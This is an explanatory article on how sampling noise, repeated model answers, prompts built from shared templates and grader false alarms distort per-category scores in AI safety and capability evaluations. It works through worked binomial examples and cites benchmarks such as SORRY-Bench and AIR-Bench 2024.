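# Noise in small categories of AI evaluation scores

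## What a per-category score is and why its bins are small

An AI evaluation is a test in which people give a model a set of prompts or tasks and grade its responses. Most evaluations produce a headline number, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused. In many, the evaluators also group the same results by type of harm, school subject, language or task length, and give each group its own score. These breakdowns appear on public leaderboards for academic benchmarks and in system cards, the documents developers publish alongside a new model.

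A breakdown by group can mislead when a group has only a few prompts or the model almost never fails, because one or two responses then determine the group's score. Chance alone will make some groups look bad and others flawless. Judging how far to trust such scores requires a few terms and some mostly elementary statistics.

### From prompts to a score

An item is one test prompt, question or task. A category, or bin, is a group of items whose results evaluators report as one score. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), for example, measures how often language models carry out unsafe requests in each of 44 categories. The researchers pooled requests from ten earlier datasets and had a language model, GPT-4, sort them by topic. When a request fitted no topic, four of the researchers read it and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. Many of the final categories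 had too few requests, so the team wrote new ones until every category had ten. They then ran 56 models on all 440 requests, and a small language model trained on human judgements labelled each response as fulfilment or refusal. A tested model's score in a category is the share of the ten requests it fulfilled.

If fulfilling an unsafe request counts as a failure, a category's observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of items in the category. With ten items, the rate can take only eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Changing the score of one response, perhaps because the grader misread it, moves the rate by ten points.

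The observed rate describes ten particular requests. Evaluators usually want to know how the model handles a whole category of requests, such as harassment. The underlying rate is the failure rate the model would show over an unlimited supply of requests of that kind, and sampling noise is the chance difference between the two rates. This noise shrinks slowly as a category gains items.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, also distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance over the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider margin of error because the benchmark's questions are a selection from that universe. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence that they differ beyond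 it remains weak.

A reasonable alternative is to treat the complete evaluation set as the whole population, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. A category's true rate is then the model's average over every item in that category. Under this definition, an evaluator who has graded all ten harassment requests in the set has no sampling error. Her score is correct for those ten requests, but she still knows little about how the model would handle a new one.

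### What an average hides

There is a strong case for breaking scores down by category. Suppose a model fulfilled all ten requests in one SORRY-Bench category and refused everything else. Its overall failure rate would be 10 out of 440, or 2.3%, which would make it look like a safe model that fails occasionally. Real results are less extreme but still uneven. Xie and colleagues found that their 56 models fulfilled, on average, only 9% to 11% of requests in the categories for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. Whether giving legal advice counts as a failure depends on who is deploying the model, and a breakdown lets each user ignore the categories that do not matter to them.

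Dividing a category more finely can reveal differences that its overall score hides. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the safety benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* from a list of 314 risks that they and others had extracted from government regulations and company policies. The 22 models they tested refused hate speech requests more consistently than any other type. Within hate speech, however, nearly all the models refused prompts about age, while many often complied with prompts about genetic information, gender or occupation. Because this pattern recurs across many models, a quirk in one model's responses cannot explain it, but an unlucky choice of prompts could. Every model faced the same small set of prompts about occupation, and if those happened to be mild, all the refusal rates would drop together.

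Reporting results group by group is called disaggregated evaluation in the statistical literature, and much of the work on it comes from research on fairness, where the groups are people. For example, a hospital algorithm may do well on average but badly for elderly women of one ethnicity. Model rankings have a similar weakness. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and checked whether each winner's lead was large relative to the variation between tasks, whether the winner did better on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether the ranking stayed the same after a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the winners failed at least one check. Oh reasonably interprets this as evidence that averages conceal uneven performance. But the second check counts a task as won or lost however small the margin, so if tasks have few questions, some of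 the unevenness will be sampling noise.

### Few items and few failures

A sparse bin is a category with so few items, or so few expected failures, that one or two outcomes visibly change its score. A category can have either problem without the other.

If a model gets about half of a set of 20 hard exam questions wrong, it has plenty of failures, around ten. The score is still coarse because there are so few questions that each is worth five percentage points.

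Now take a safety category with 500 prompts and a model whose underlying failure rate is 0.2%. The expected number of failures is the number of items times the rate:

500 × 0.002 = 1

If a model fails about one prompt in 500, a category of 500 prompts has one expected failure, and the score depends on whether it occurs. The category scores 0% with no failures, 0.2% with one, and 0.4% with two. These differences are small in percentage points, but going from one failure to two doubles the rate and will look like a spike on a chart scaled to fit such small numbers. Evaluators would need 5,000 prompts to expect even ten failures. The better a model behaves, the more of its safety categories have this problem, and readers can't tell from the item count printed beside the score.

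Expense is one reason for low item counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Position* that evaluators of advanced models increasingly favour specialised tests with expert labels, which cost more per item and therefore have fewer items. They cite CUAD, a test of contract understanding with 510 documents covering 25 types of contract. Law students and experienced attorneys labelled the documents at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each.

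Bins shrink quickly as a benchmark divides its prompts into finer categories. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts, an average of about 1,400 for each of its four broadest risk categories. Its three finer levels have 16, 45 and 314 categories, and the average falls to 356, 127 and 18. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect in a set of 5,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produces 32 subgroups, of which eight have fewer than ten members and nearly half have fewer than 25. Some measures use only part of a subgroup. A false-negative rate, for example, counts only the patients who returned to hospital, so a subgroup of six may contain no usable cases.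 Herlihy and colleagues note that analysts tend to drop the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which removes the noise but also any chance of finding a problem specific to those groups.

### Bin sizes in published evaluations

Small bins are common in the evaluations that researchers used in 2025 and 2026. LiveBench, a general test of language models whose makers regularly replace its questions, is a mid-range example. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) aimed for 40 to 100 questions in each of its 18 tasks and reached 1,000 in total, which agrees with the average of 55 per task that Bowyer and colleagues give. Even a large benchmark can have small bins if an evaluator grades only a sample of its questions. Kawano and colleagues worked with 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and studied what happens when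 an evaluator grades a tenth of them to save money, which leaves about 27 questions for each of 34 task types.

Tasks can also be grouped by length, and long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The bin that matters most for the strongest models, tasks of eight hours or longer, grew from 14 to 31 tasks and is still small.

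RewardBench 2 has relatively large categories. It tests reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and other models that act as judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,865 items in six domains: 495 on staying on topic, 475 on factual accuracy, 450 on safety, 183 on mathematics, 160 on following precise instructions, and 102 questions with several equally good answers.

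| Evaluation | Items | Categories | Items per category | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 unsafe topics | 10 in each | Xie and colleagues |
| FrontierMath, early 2025 | about 300 | 23 areas of mathematics | 13 on average, some under 3 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 risks | 18 on average | Zeng and colleagues |
| CUAD | 510 | 25 contract types | 20 on average | Bowyer and colleagues |
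| Open LLM Leaderboard, one-tenth sample | 932 | 34 task types | 27 on average | Kawano and colleagues |
| METR's task collection | 228 | tasks of 8 hours or longer | 31 | METR |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 18 tasks | about 55 on average | White and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 6 domains | 102 to 495 | Malik and colleagues |

Some of these figures overstate the variety of the prompts. Zeng and colleagues began with only five to ten prompts per risk and made the rest by rewording those in dialect or with an appeal to authority, so the 18 prompts in a typical category contain fewer than 18 distinct ideas.

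Reported results can also leave out some of a benchmark's items. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) used five of the six RewardBench 2 domains and reported 159 items on precise instructions and 441 on safety, compared with official counts of 160 and 450. They mention that a cloud provider's content filter refused some queries, which probably explains the gap, since nine of the ten missing items are safety prompts. Losing nine of 450 items hardly affects the noise, but it may still bias the score, because a content filter is most likely to remove the prompts that look most dangerous.

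Even 159 items leave room for error. When Lail and Markham added a one-sentence grading criterion to a judge model's instructions, its accuracy on the precise-instruction items went from 34.0% to 32.1%. That is a drop of three correct judgements, from 54 to 51, which Lail and Markham rightly describe as well within noise. Each item in a small domain also has more effect on the overall score, because Malik and colleagues compute that score as an unweighted average of the six domains. One item on precise instructions moves it about three times as far as one item on staying on topic.

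### An invented example

In real evaluations, nobody knows the underlying failure rates, so it is hard to see how much scores vary by chance alone. An invented example with a known rate makes this easier to see. Suppose a model takes a safety test of 1,000 prompts, 25 in each of 40 categories, and its underlying failure rate is exactly 2% in every category. Evaluators who don't know this rate obtain the following results.

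| Failures in the category | Observed rate | Number of categories | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8% | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 12% | 1 | 3 |
| All categories | 2.1% | 40 | 21 |

The overall failure rate, 21 in 1,000 prompts, is very close to the true rate of 2%. The rates for the 40 categories can't be that close, because each category has only 25 prompts and so an expected 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 failures. The number of failures must be whole, so the nearest scores a category can get are 0% and 4%.

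An evaluator with this table would probably start looking for a cause of the 12% failure rate in one category, which is six times the model's real rate but due entirely to chance. Before that, she might ask how surprising the result is. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. Here it is the probability of three or more failures in 25 prompts for a model that fails no more often in this category than in the others. A low p-value makes chance a less plausible explanation, but people often misread it as the probability that chance is the explanation.

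## How equal categories produce unequal scores

If a model fails on 2% of prompts in every category, a particular category of 25 prompts has about a 1.3% chance of showing three or more failures. Across the evaluator's 40 categories, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, so a single such category is not strong evidence of a real weakness. Sampling noise also explains why more than half of her categories have perfect scores.

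### The standard error

Score each response 1 if the model failed and 0 if it did not, so that the observed rate is the average of the scores. Call the underlying rate p and the number of items n. A single score misses p by 1 − p when the model fails, which happens with probability p. It misses by p when the model does not fail, which happens with probability 1 − p. Statisticians square the misses before averaging them, so that misses in opposite directions don't cancel, and call the result the variance:

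p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If the items are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, their variances add. The total number of failures then has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root returns the result to the units of the score. This is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the underlying one:

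standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beneath every evaluation score. In his example with two fictional models, the standard error of a score is 0.7 percentage points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions and about 3 points on a coding test of 164 questions. The table below applies the standard error formula to a rare failure and a common one, and also shows the value of a single item.

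| Items in the category | Standard error at a 2% rate | Standard error at a 20% rate | Value of one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 points | 12.6 points | 10 points |
| 25 | 2.8 points | 8.0 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | 1 point |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, credits this result to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who published it in 1730, and describes how ignorance of it affected English coinage. From 1150, inspectors weighed about 100 coins together and allowed the total to be off by 1/400 of its proper weight, the same fraction as for one coin. But the errors of 100 independent coins partly cancel, so their total error is typically only ten times that of a single coin, which made the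 allowance for the batch ten times too generous. According to Wainer, someone at the mint could stay within the limits while picking out the heavy coins, recasting them at the correct weight and keeping the spare gold.

The standard error of a score on a category of 25 prompts is more than six times as large as that of the score on the full test of 1,000. An evaluator who expects the category score to be nearly as steady as the full score makes the opposite mistake.

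As failures become rarer, their standard errors shrink in percentage points, as the table shows, but grow relative to the failure rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that the noise in a single graded response is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and vanishes as an item becomes trivially easy or impossibly hard. With 25 items, the standard error is 0.4 times the rate when the rate is 20%, and 1.4 times the rate when it is 2%. For rare failures, this ratio is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, np. A category with 0.5 expected failures can therefore easily show zero failures, or one, which is double its underlying rate. This is true of both 25 prompts with a 2% failure rate and 250 prompts with a 0.2% rate.

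### Steps and lopsided scores

The standard error gives the typical size of the error in a score but not the shape of the distribution of scores, which is unusual in small categories. For one thing, scores move in steps of 1/n, where n is the number of tasks. One task is worth 0.2 percentage points in SWE-bench, which has 500 software problems, and 1.1 points in Terminal-Bench, which has 89 system-administration tasks (Truong and Koyejo, *AI Measurement Science*, 2025). Dividing a benchmark into categories makes the steps much larger. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, has 155 cases in 30 categories, so one case in an average category is worth nearly 20 points. The paper sensibly reports the exact counts with their denominators and presents the category results as observed patterns rather than a precise ranking.

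Steps matter most when they are larger than the standard error. At a 2% rate with 25 prompts, a step is 4 points and the standard error is 2.8 points. A category would need at least 50 prompts to score exactly 2%. Steps also distort cut-offs. If a dashboard colours every category above 5% red, a category of 25 prompts turns red at two failures, as it would with a cut-off of 4% or 7%. A category of ten prompts turns red at its first failure.

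The scores are also lopsided. A failure rate cannot fall below zero, so a category with a 2% underlying rate can score at most 2 points too low, but it can score 6 or 10 points too high. The errors still average out to zero over many repetitions, because frequent small underestimates offset rarer, sometimes larger overestimates. About 60% of such categories score 2 points too low, 31% score 2 points too high, and 9% score at least 6 points too high. On a chart, most of these categories show no failures, with an occasional spike.

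When failures are more common, the count falls above and below its average almost equally often. At a 20% failure rate, a category of 25 prompts has five failures on average. It has fewer than five in 42% of tests, exactly five in 20% and more than five in 38%. It has none in fewer than one in 250 tests.

The lopsidedness causes trouble when evaluators apply the formula to real results. The underlying rate is unknown, so they usually substitute the observed rate, as Miller does. For a category with no failures in 25 prompts, this gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/25) = 0. In the invented example, the evaluator would compute a standard error of zero for 24 categories in which it is really 2.8 points. Miller bases his method on a theorem that requires many more questions than a small category has.

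### The chance of a spike somewhere

For a category of 25 prompts, the probability of each score is easy to compute directly, without approximations. The model passes any one prompt with probability 0.98, so it passes all 25 with probability 0.98²⁵, or 0.60. It can fail exactly one prompt in 25 ways, each with probability 0.02 × 0.98²⁴, for a total of 0.31. It can fail exactly two in 300 ways, each with probability 0.02² × 0.98²³, for a total of 0.075.

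| Failures in 25 prompts | Observed rate | Probability | Expected number among 40 categories | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.603 | 24.1 | 24 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.308 | 12.3 | 12 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.075 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 12% or more | 0.013 | 0.5 | 1 |

The result in the example is to be expected. Each category has a 0.089 probability of two or more failures, and so a 0.911 probability of fewer than two. The probability that all 40 categories have fewer than two is 0.911⁴⁰, or about 0.02, which leaves a 98% chance that at least one category shows 8% or more. The same calculation for three or more failures, a score of at least 12%, gives 1 − 0.9868⁴⁰, or 41%. If the test had 314 categories of this size, as many as AIR-Bench 2024 has, the chance of at least one such score would be above 98%.

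The evaluator's 1.3% would be correct if she had picked the category without looking at the scores. But she picked it because it had the tallest bar, and the figure for the tallest of 40 bars is 41%. Statisticians have several corrections for examining many categories at once, which come up again in the discussion of tests for whether the categories differ at all.

The overall spread of the scores is also close to what noise alone would produce. The standard deviation of the 40 observed rates, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, is 3.0 points, and the formula predicts 2.8. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the general rule that the variance of estimates of models' abilities equals the variance of the true values plus the average squared standard error. Noisy estimates therefore tend to spread out more than the true values. In this example the true values are all equal, so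 the whole spread comes from noise.

### Why the best and the worst categories are small

The invented categories are all the same size. In most real breakdowns the sizes differ, and the smallest categories tend to have both the highest and the lowest scores. In the next table, the underlying rate stays at 2% and only the number of prompts changes.

| Items in the category | Chance of a perfect score | Chance of a score above 5% |
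|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 25 | 60% | 9% |
| 100 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | almost none | almost none |

One failure in a category of ten prompts is a 10% failure rate, so the category is either perfect or above 5%. If 20 categories had ten prompts each and another 20 had a hundred, all with the same underlying failure rate of 2%, an evaluator could expect about 16 of the small categories to be perfect but fewer than three of the large ones. She could also expect three or four of the small categories to be above 5%, and probably none of the large ones.

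Wainer describes the same pattern in kidney cancer. The American counties with the lowest tenth of kidney-cancer rates are mostly very rural and lie in the Midwest, South and West. So do the counties with the highest tenth, which are also mostly very rural and often right next to the first group. Both groups have small populations, which explains their extreme rates better than clean air and fresh food in one group or poverty and poor medical care in the other. In a county of 100 people, no cancer deaths puts the county in the lowest group and a single death puts it among the highest. When Wainer plots rates against population, the small counties range from 0 to 20 per 100,000, while the largest all lie near 5. The statistician Andrew Gelman has long used cancer rates as a teaching example and reports that most of his students get it wrong every year (Gelman 2005).

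Splitting a national survey by state also produces smaller samples. Gelman (2016) calculated that a survey of 3,121 Americans would include about seven people from North Dakota, fewer than the ten prompts in a SORRY-Bench category.

Small groups crowd the extremes even when the groups really do differ. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, took their sample sizes from a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,677 homes. The number of homes per county ran from 1 to 261. They then worked out what would happen if true radon levels varied from county to county with no geographical pattern, and an analyst highlighted roughly the top tenth of county averages. By their formula, a county with one measured home has about a 20% chance of making the list, and a county with 261 has about 7%. Since thinly sampled counties lie near one another, the highlighted ones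 form regional patterns that have nothing to do with radon. (Adjusting the estimates for sample size, which the section on borrowing information takes up, creates the opposite problem.)

Something similar could easily happen in an AI evaluation. If prompts about biology and chemistry need expensive experts, those categories will be smaller than the rest. They will then rank near the top or bottom more often than their true rates warrant, and a reader may conclude that the model behaves erratically on science.

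A small category's score can be noisy without leaning in a particular direction. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) point out that the plain average for a topic is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel over many samples. But an evaluator usually has only one sample. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples from large question sets and compared the resulting estimates with the full-set scores. For topics with 15 questions or fewer, a prediction that used data from other topics tended to be closer to the full-set score than the topic's own average was.

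In the 1990s, supporters of small schools noticed that small schools were unusually common among the top performers. Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013) gives possible explanations from both supporters and opponents. Supporters can point to individual attention and a sense of community, while opponents can say that small schools screen out children with disabilities and expel difficult ones. Both explanations address only the top of the list. Wainer and his colleague Harris Zwerling looked at both ends, using fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, about four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Nine of the 50 worst were also among the 50 smallest. A line through all the fifth-grade scores, plotted against school size, was nearly flat, which suggests that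 size had little effect on the average score.

That last check matters because size can have a real effect even when noise produces extreme scores. In the eleventh grade, small schools were again overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scores, but larger schools also did better on average, perhaps because they can afford more specialised teachers. Wainer goes beyond his evidence when he blames ignorance of the equation for more than a billion dollars of spending. The $1.7 billion he cites from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation went to education projects in general, and he examined only one of the claimed benefits of small schools.

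His road safety example is weaker still. An insurer ranked the 200 largest American cities by the average number of years between a driver's accidents, and none of the ten most populous cities appeared among the ten safest or the ten least safe. That would happen about one time in three even if size had nothing to do with the ranking. Even the smallest city on these lists has more than 120,000 people and probably enough accidents each year to give a fairly steady average, and the real differences between cities may well be large.

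### Reading a bar chart of the 40 categories

A bar chart of the invented example would show bars for 16 categories and nothing for the other 24. If the vertical axis were scaled to the tallest bar, that category would stand out sharply, even though its bar would represent only three failed prompts.

The model's underlying failure rate is 2% in every category, and with fresh prompts the tallest bar would probably be in a different place. Most readers would still start with that bar and conclude that the model has a blind spot. The category's name would then suggest a cause. Someone will suspect that the model learned from careless health forums if the category is medical advice, or that its safety training covered too little financial crime if the category is fraud, and either theory could sound convincing.

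Categories with no observed failures are just as misleading, though people are less likely to question good results. A developer might announce that the model is safe in 24 of 40 categories and monitor those less closely. If users sent 1,000 requests a day in one of those categories, the model would fail on about 20 of them.

Even when every category has the same failure rate, chance puts an average of 38% of all failures in the three or four categories that happen to have two or more. Here, four categories, a tenth of the total, contain nine of the 21 failures, or 43%. Retraining the model on those four might look efficient to an engineer with a limited budget, but they are no worse than the others, so eliminating every failure in them would reduce the model's overall failure rate by only a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%.

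A shared theme is probably the hardest of these explanations to resist. Suppose the evaluators had sorted the 40 categories into eight families of five, such as cybercrime or self-harm. If the four tallest bars were placed at random, there would be a 52% chance that at least two fell in the same family. Those two would still seem to confirm each other, and the family would look like the underlying problem.

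## Noise from repeated answers, related prompts and graders

The calculations so far assumed that the 25 prompts in a category are unrelated and that the grader makes no mistakes. They also used only one answer per prompt, although a model may answer the same prompt differently next time. When evaluators collect several answers to each prompt, write prompts in batches or rely on an imperfect grader, they can know much less about a category than the number of graded responses suggests.

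### The same prompt, answered again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the noise in a score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because the model's answers to a fixed question vary. Data noise arises because questions differ in difficulty and the evaluator happened to pick these ones. The two variances add up:

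total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose pᵢ is the chance that the model fails prompt i on any one run, and p is the average of the pᵢ. The data variance is the variance of the pᵢ across prompts, and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Their sum is p(1 − p), the same quantity as in the standard error formula, so with one answer per prompt the ordinary standard error covers both kinds of noise.

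Averaging repeated answers to the same prompts reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires new prompts. For example, suppose an erratic model has a 2% chance of failing any prompt, while a consistent model always fails the same 2% of prompts and passes the rest. On a single run of 25 random prompts, both have a standard error of 2.8 points. If the evaluator runs every prompt ten times, the erratic model's 250 answers are as informative as answers to 250 separate prompts, and its standard error falls to 0.9 points. The consistent model's standard error stays at 2.8 points because it gives the same answers each time.

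Real models fall in between. Wang found that a model's chances of success on individual questions closely follow a particular beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a single model, that curve implies an even split between the two kinds of noise. In a category of 25 prompts with a 2% failure rate, averaging five answers per prompt instead of one would lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.2 points, and no number of answers could bring it below 2.0. Wang's rounded figures for HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, are consistent with an even split. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points with one answer per question and 4 points after averaging many.

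Prediction noise makes up a larger share of the total noise when an evaluator compares two models question by question, because similar models struggle with the same questions and much of the data noise cancels. In these comparisons on MATH500, a mathematics test for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, prediction noise was typically around twice the data noise. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times the data noise. These ratios don't apply to a single model's score in one category. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the split between prediction noise and data noise for rare safety failures is still unknown.

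A small pilot can estimate it. In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed wrote the benefit of repetition in terms of r, the data variance as a share of the total. With k answers per prompt, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k)

which never falls below √r. They measured r for the difference between two ways of prompting a model on exam questions, and their estimates ran from about 0 to 0.89. At 0.89, five runs per question narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%. They suggest starting with three to five runs and using the results to decide whether more are worthwhile.

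The most serious mistake with repeated answers is to count each one as another prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 answers from each model, or 30 per scenario. The repeated answers were nearly identical, so treating them as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then computing the standard error across questions.

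Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, does not solve the problem either. Miller points out that this may turn prediction noise into data noise. A question that the model usually gets right becomes one it always gets right, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce the noise. Wang measured this on the coding test CRUXEval. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total barely changed.

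The definition of a failure can also shift the score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a system card whose developer graded 1,640 responses, five per prompt, but reported the number of prompts with a problem. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from that count. The two rates may differ widely. If a prompt counts as failed when any of its five answers fails, the erratic model fails 9.6% of prompts, while the consistent model still fails 2%.

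### Prompts from one template

Evaluators often write prompts in families, by changing the details of a template or by rewording one request, as Zeng and colleagues did for AIR-Bench 2024. A model that fails on one version will often fail on the others, so a related prompt adds less information than an unrelated one, though more than a repeat of the same prompt.

Suppose a category has n prompts in families of m, and the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same family is r. Each prompt contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of failures, as before. It also contributes r × p(1 − p) for each of the m − 1 other prompts in its family, because their errors tend to go the same way and do not cancel. The variance therefore grows by a factor that the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965:

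design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. If the evaluator's 25 prompts came from five templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the effective sample size would be about eight. The standard error of the category score would rise from 2.8 to 4.8 points. For families of unequal size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

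Related prompts also make perfect scores and spikes more common. The next table keeps the underlying rate at 2% and models the five templates with the beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for related failures.

| | 25 independent prompts | 5 templates of 5 prompts, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect score | 60% | 79% |
| Chance of three or more failures | 1.3% | 8.1% |
| Chance of three or more failures in at least one of 40 categories | 41% | 97% |

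An evaluator who assumed independent prompts would think three or more failures in a given category six times rarer than they are.

A weak correlation can shrink the effective sample just as much if the families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, where the effective sample is 29% of the nominal one. A category of 25 prompts from a single template would then be worth about seven independent prompts. The correlation can also be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averaged 0.90 across 30 models. The design effect was about 40, so thousands of questions were worth about 130 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error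 from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

Miller's clustered standard error can be calculated without choosing a value for r. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance. For every pair of questions in the same family, it multiplies the two questions' differences from the average score, scales the product by 1/n², and adds the result to the variance. The products are mostly positive when a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, and they roughly cancel out when its results on those questions are independent. Miller applied this method to three tests using Anthropic's models.

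| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

Software now makes the calculation easier. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that uses decades-old methods to compute clustered standard errors from a table of graded items.

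However, the method works poorly in a sparse category. If the evaluator's 25 prompts come from five templates and only one prompt fails, the data can't show whether failures cluster by template. The clustered standard error is then 3.6 points, lower than the ordinary 3.9. If no prompt fails, both standard errors are zero. Evaluators can do better by estimating the correlation within templates from all 1,000 prompts and applying the resulting design effect to each category, although this assumes that templates behave similarly across categories. They can at least report the number of templates beside the number of prompts.

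### When the grader is wrong

A language model, not a human, usually grades most responses, and its mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of 1,000 prompts, and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. It will flag all 5 failures and about 10 of the 995 acceptable responses. The reported failure rate will be about 1.5%, three times the true rate, even though the grader is right about 99% of the time.

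*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the 21 automated graders that MagicSchool, an education company, runs on its products. False alarms were the main problem. Even at a rate of 1%, they could far outnumber the real failures and overwhelm the analysts who reviewed the alarms.

Random false alarms raise every category's expected score by about the same amount and add some noise, but a grader that consistently misjudges one kind of response causes a worse problem. For example, a grader that treats any mention of a drug dose as dangerous might flag 12% of the acceptable answers in the medical category. That would produce about three false flags in 25 prompts, a spike as large as the one in the invented example. A chance spike usually disappears when the evaluator tries new prompts, but this one would keep returning, and each repetition would make the supposed weakness more convincing.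 Someone has to read the flagged responses to discover the mistake.

Running the same grader again helps little, because a grader that misjudges a response once tends to misjudge it again. In an experiment in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models graded each response ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

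Evaluators can correct an overall rate if they know how often the grader errs. The flagged rate is a mixture of real failures that the grader catches and acceptable responses that it flags:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

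In the example, (1.495% − 1%) / (100% − 1%) gives the true rate of 0.5%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to language-model graders. They estimate the two error rates from responses that people have also labelled, and widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. In simulations with a rather poor grader, 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did.

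Those simulations are less reassuring when failures are rare. If an evaluator checked the grader on 200 acceptable responses, they would expect two false alarms, and the standard error of the estimated false-alarm rate would be 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.5% failure rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take nearly 10,000 labelled responses. Lee and colleagues also derive when a corrected automatic score is more precise than a score from using the same number of human labels on the test responses directly. By their formula, at a 0.5% failure rate, the grader would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time on both failures and acceptable responses. It would take less labelling to have a person read all 15 flagged responses, plus a sample of the others to look for missed failures.

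The correction is even less useful for a single small category. A category with no flags gets an estimate of about −1%, which the evaluator must round up to zero. Lee and colleagues also assume that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled responses as on the test. That assumption fails if the grader misreads the medical category, unless the evaluator has labelled enough medical responses to estimate a separate false-alarm rate for that category.

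A related method adjusts the pass mark instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the maximum acceptable failure rate into the share of answers an imperfect grader would flag at that rate. If the limit is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, it would flag 1.89% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. A developer who compared the flagged share directly with the 1% limit would reject many models that meet it.

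### Repetition in alignment evaluations

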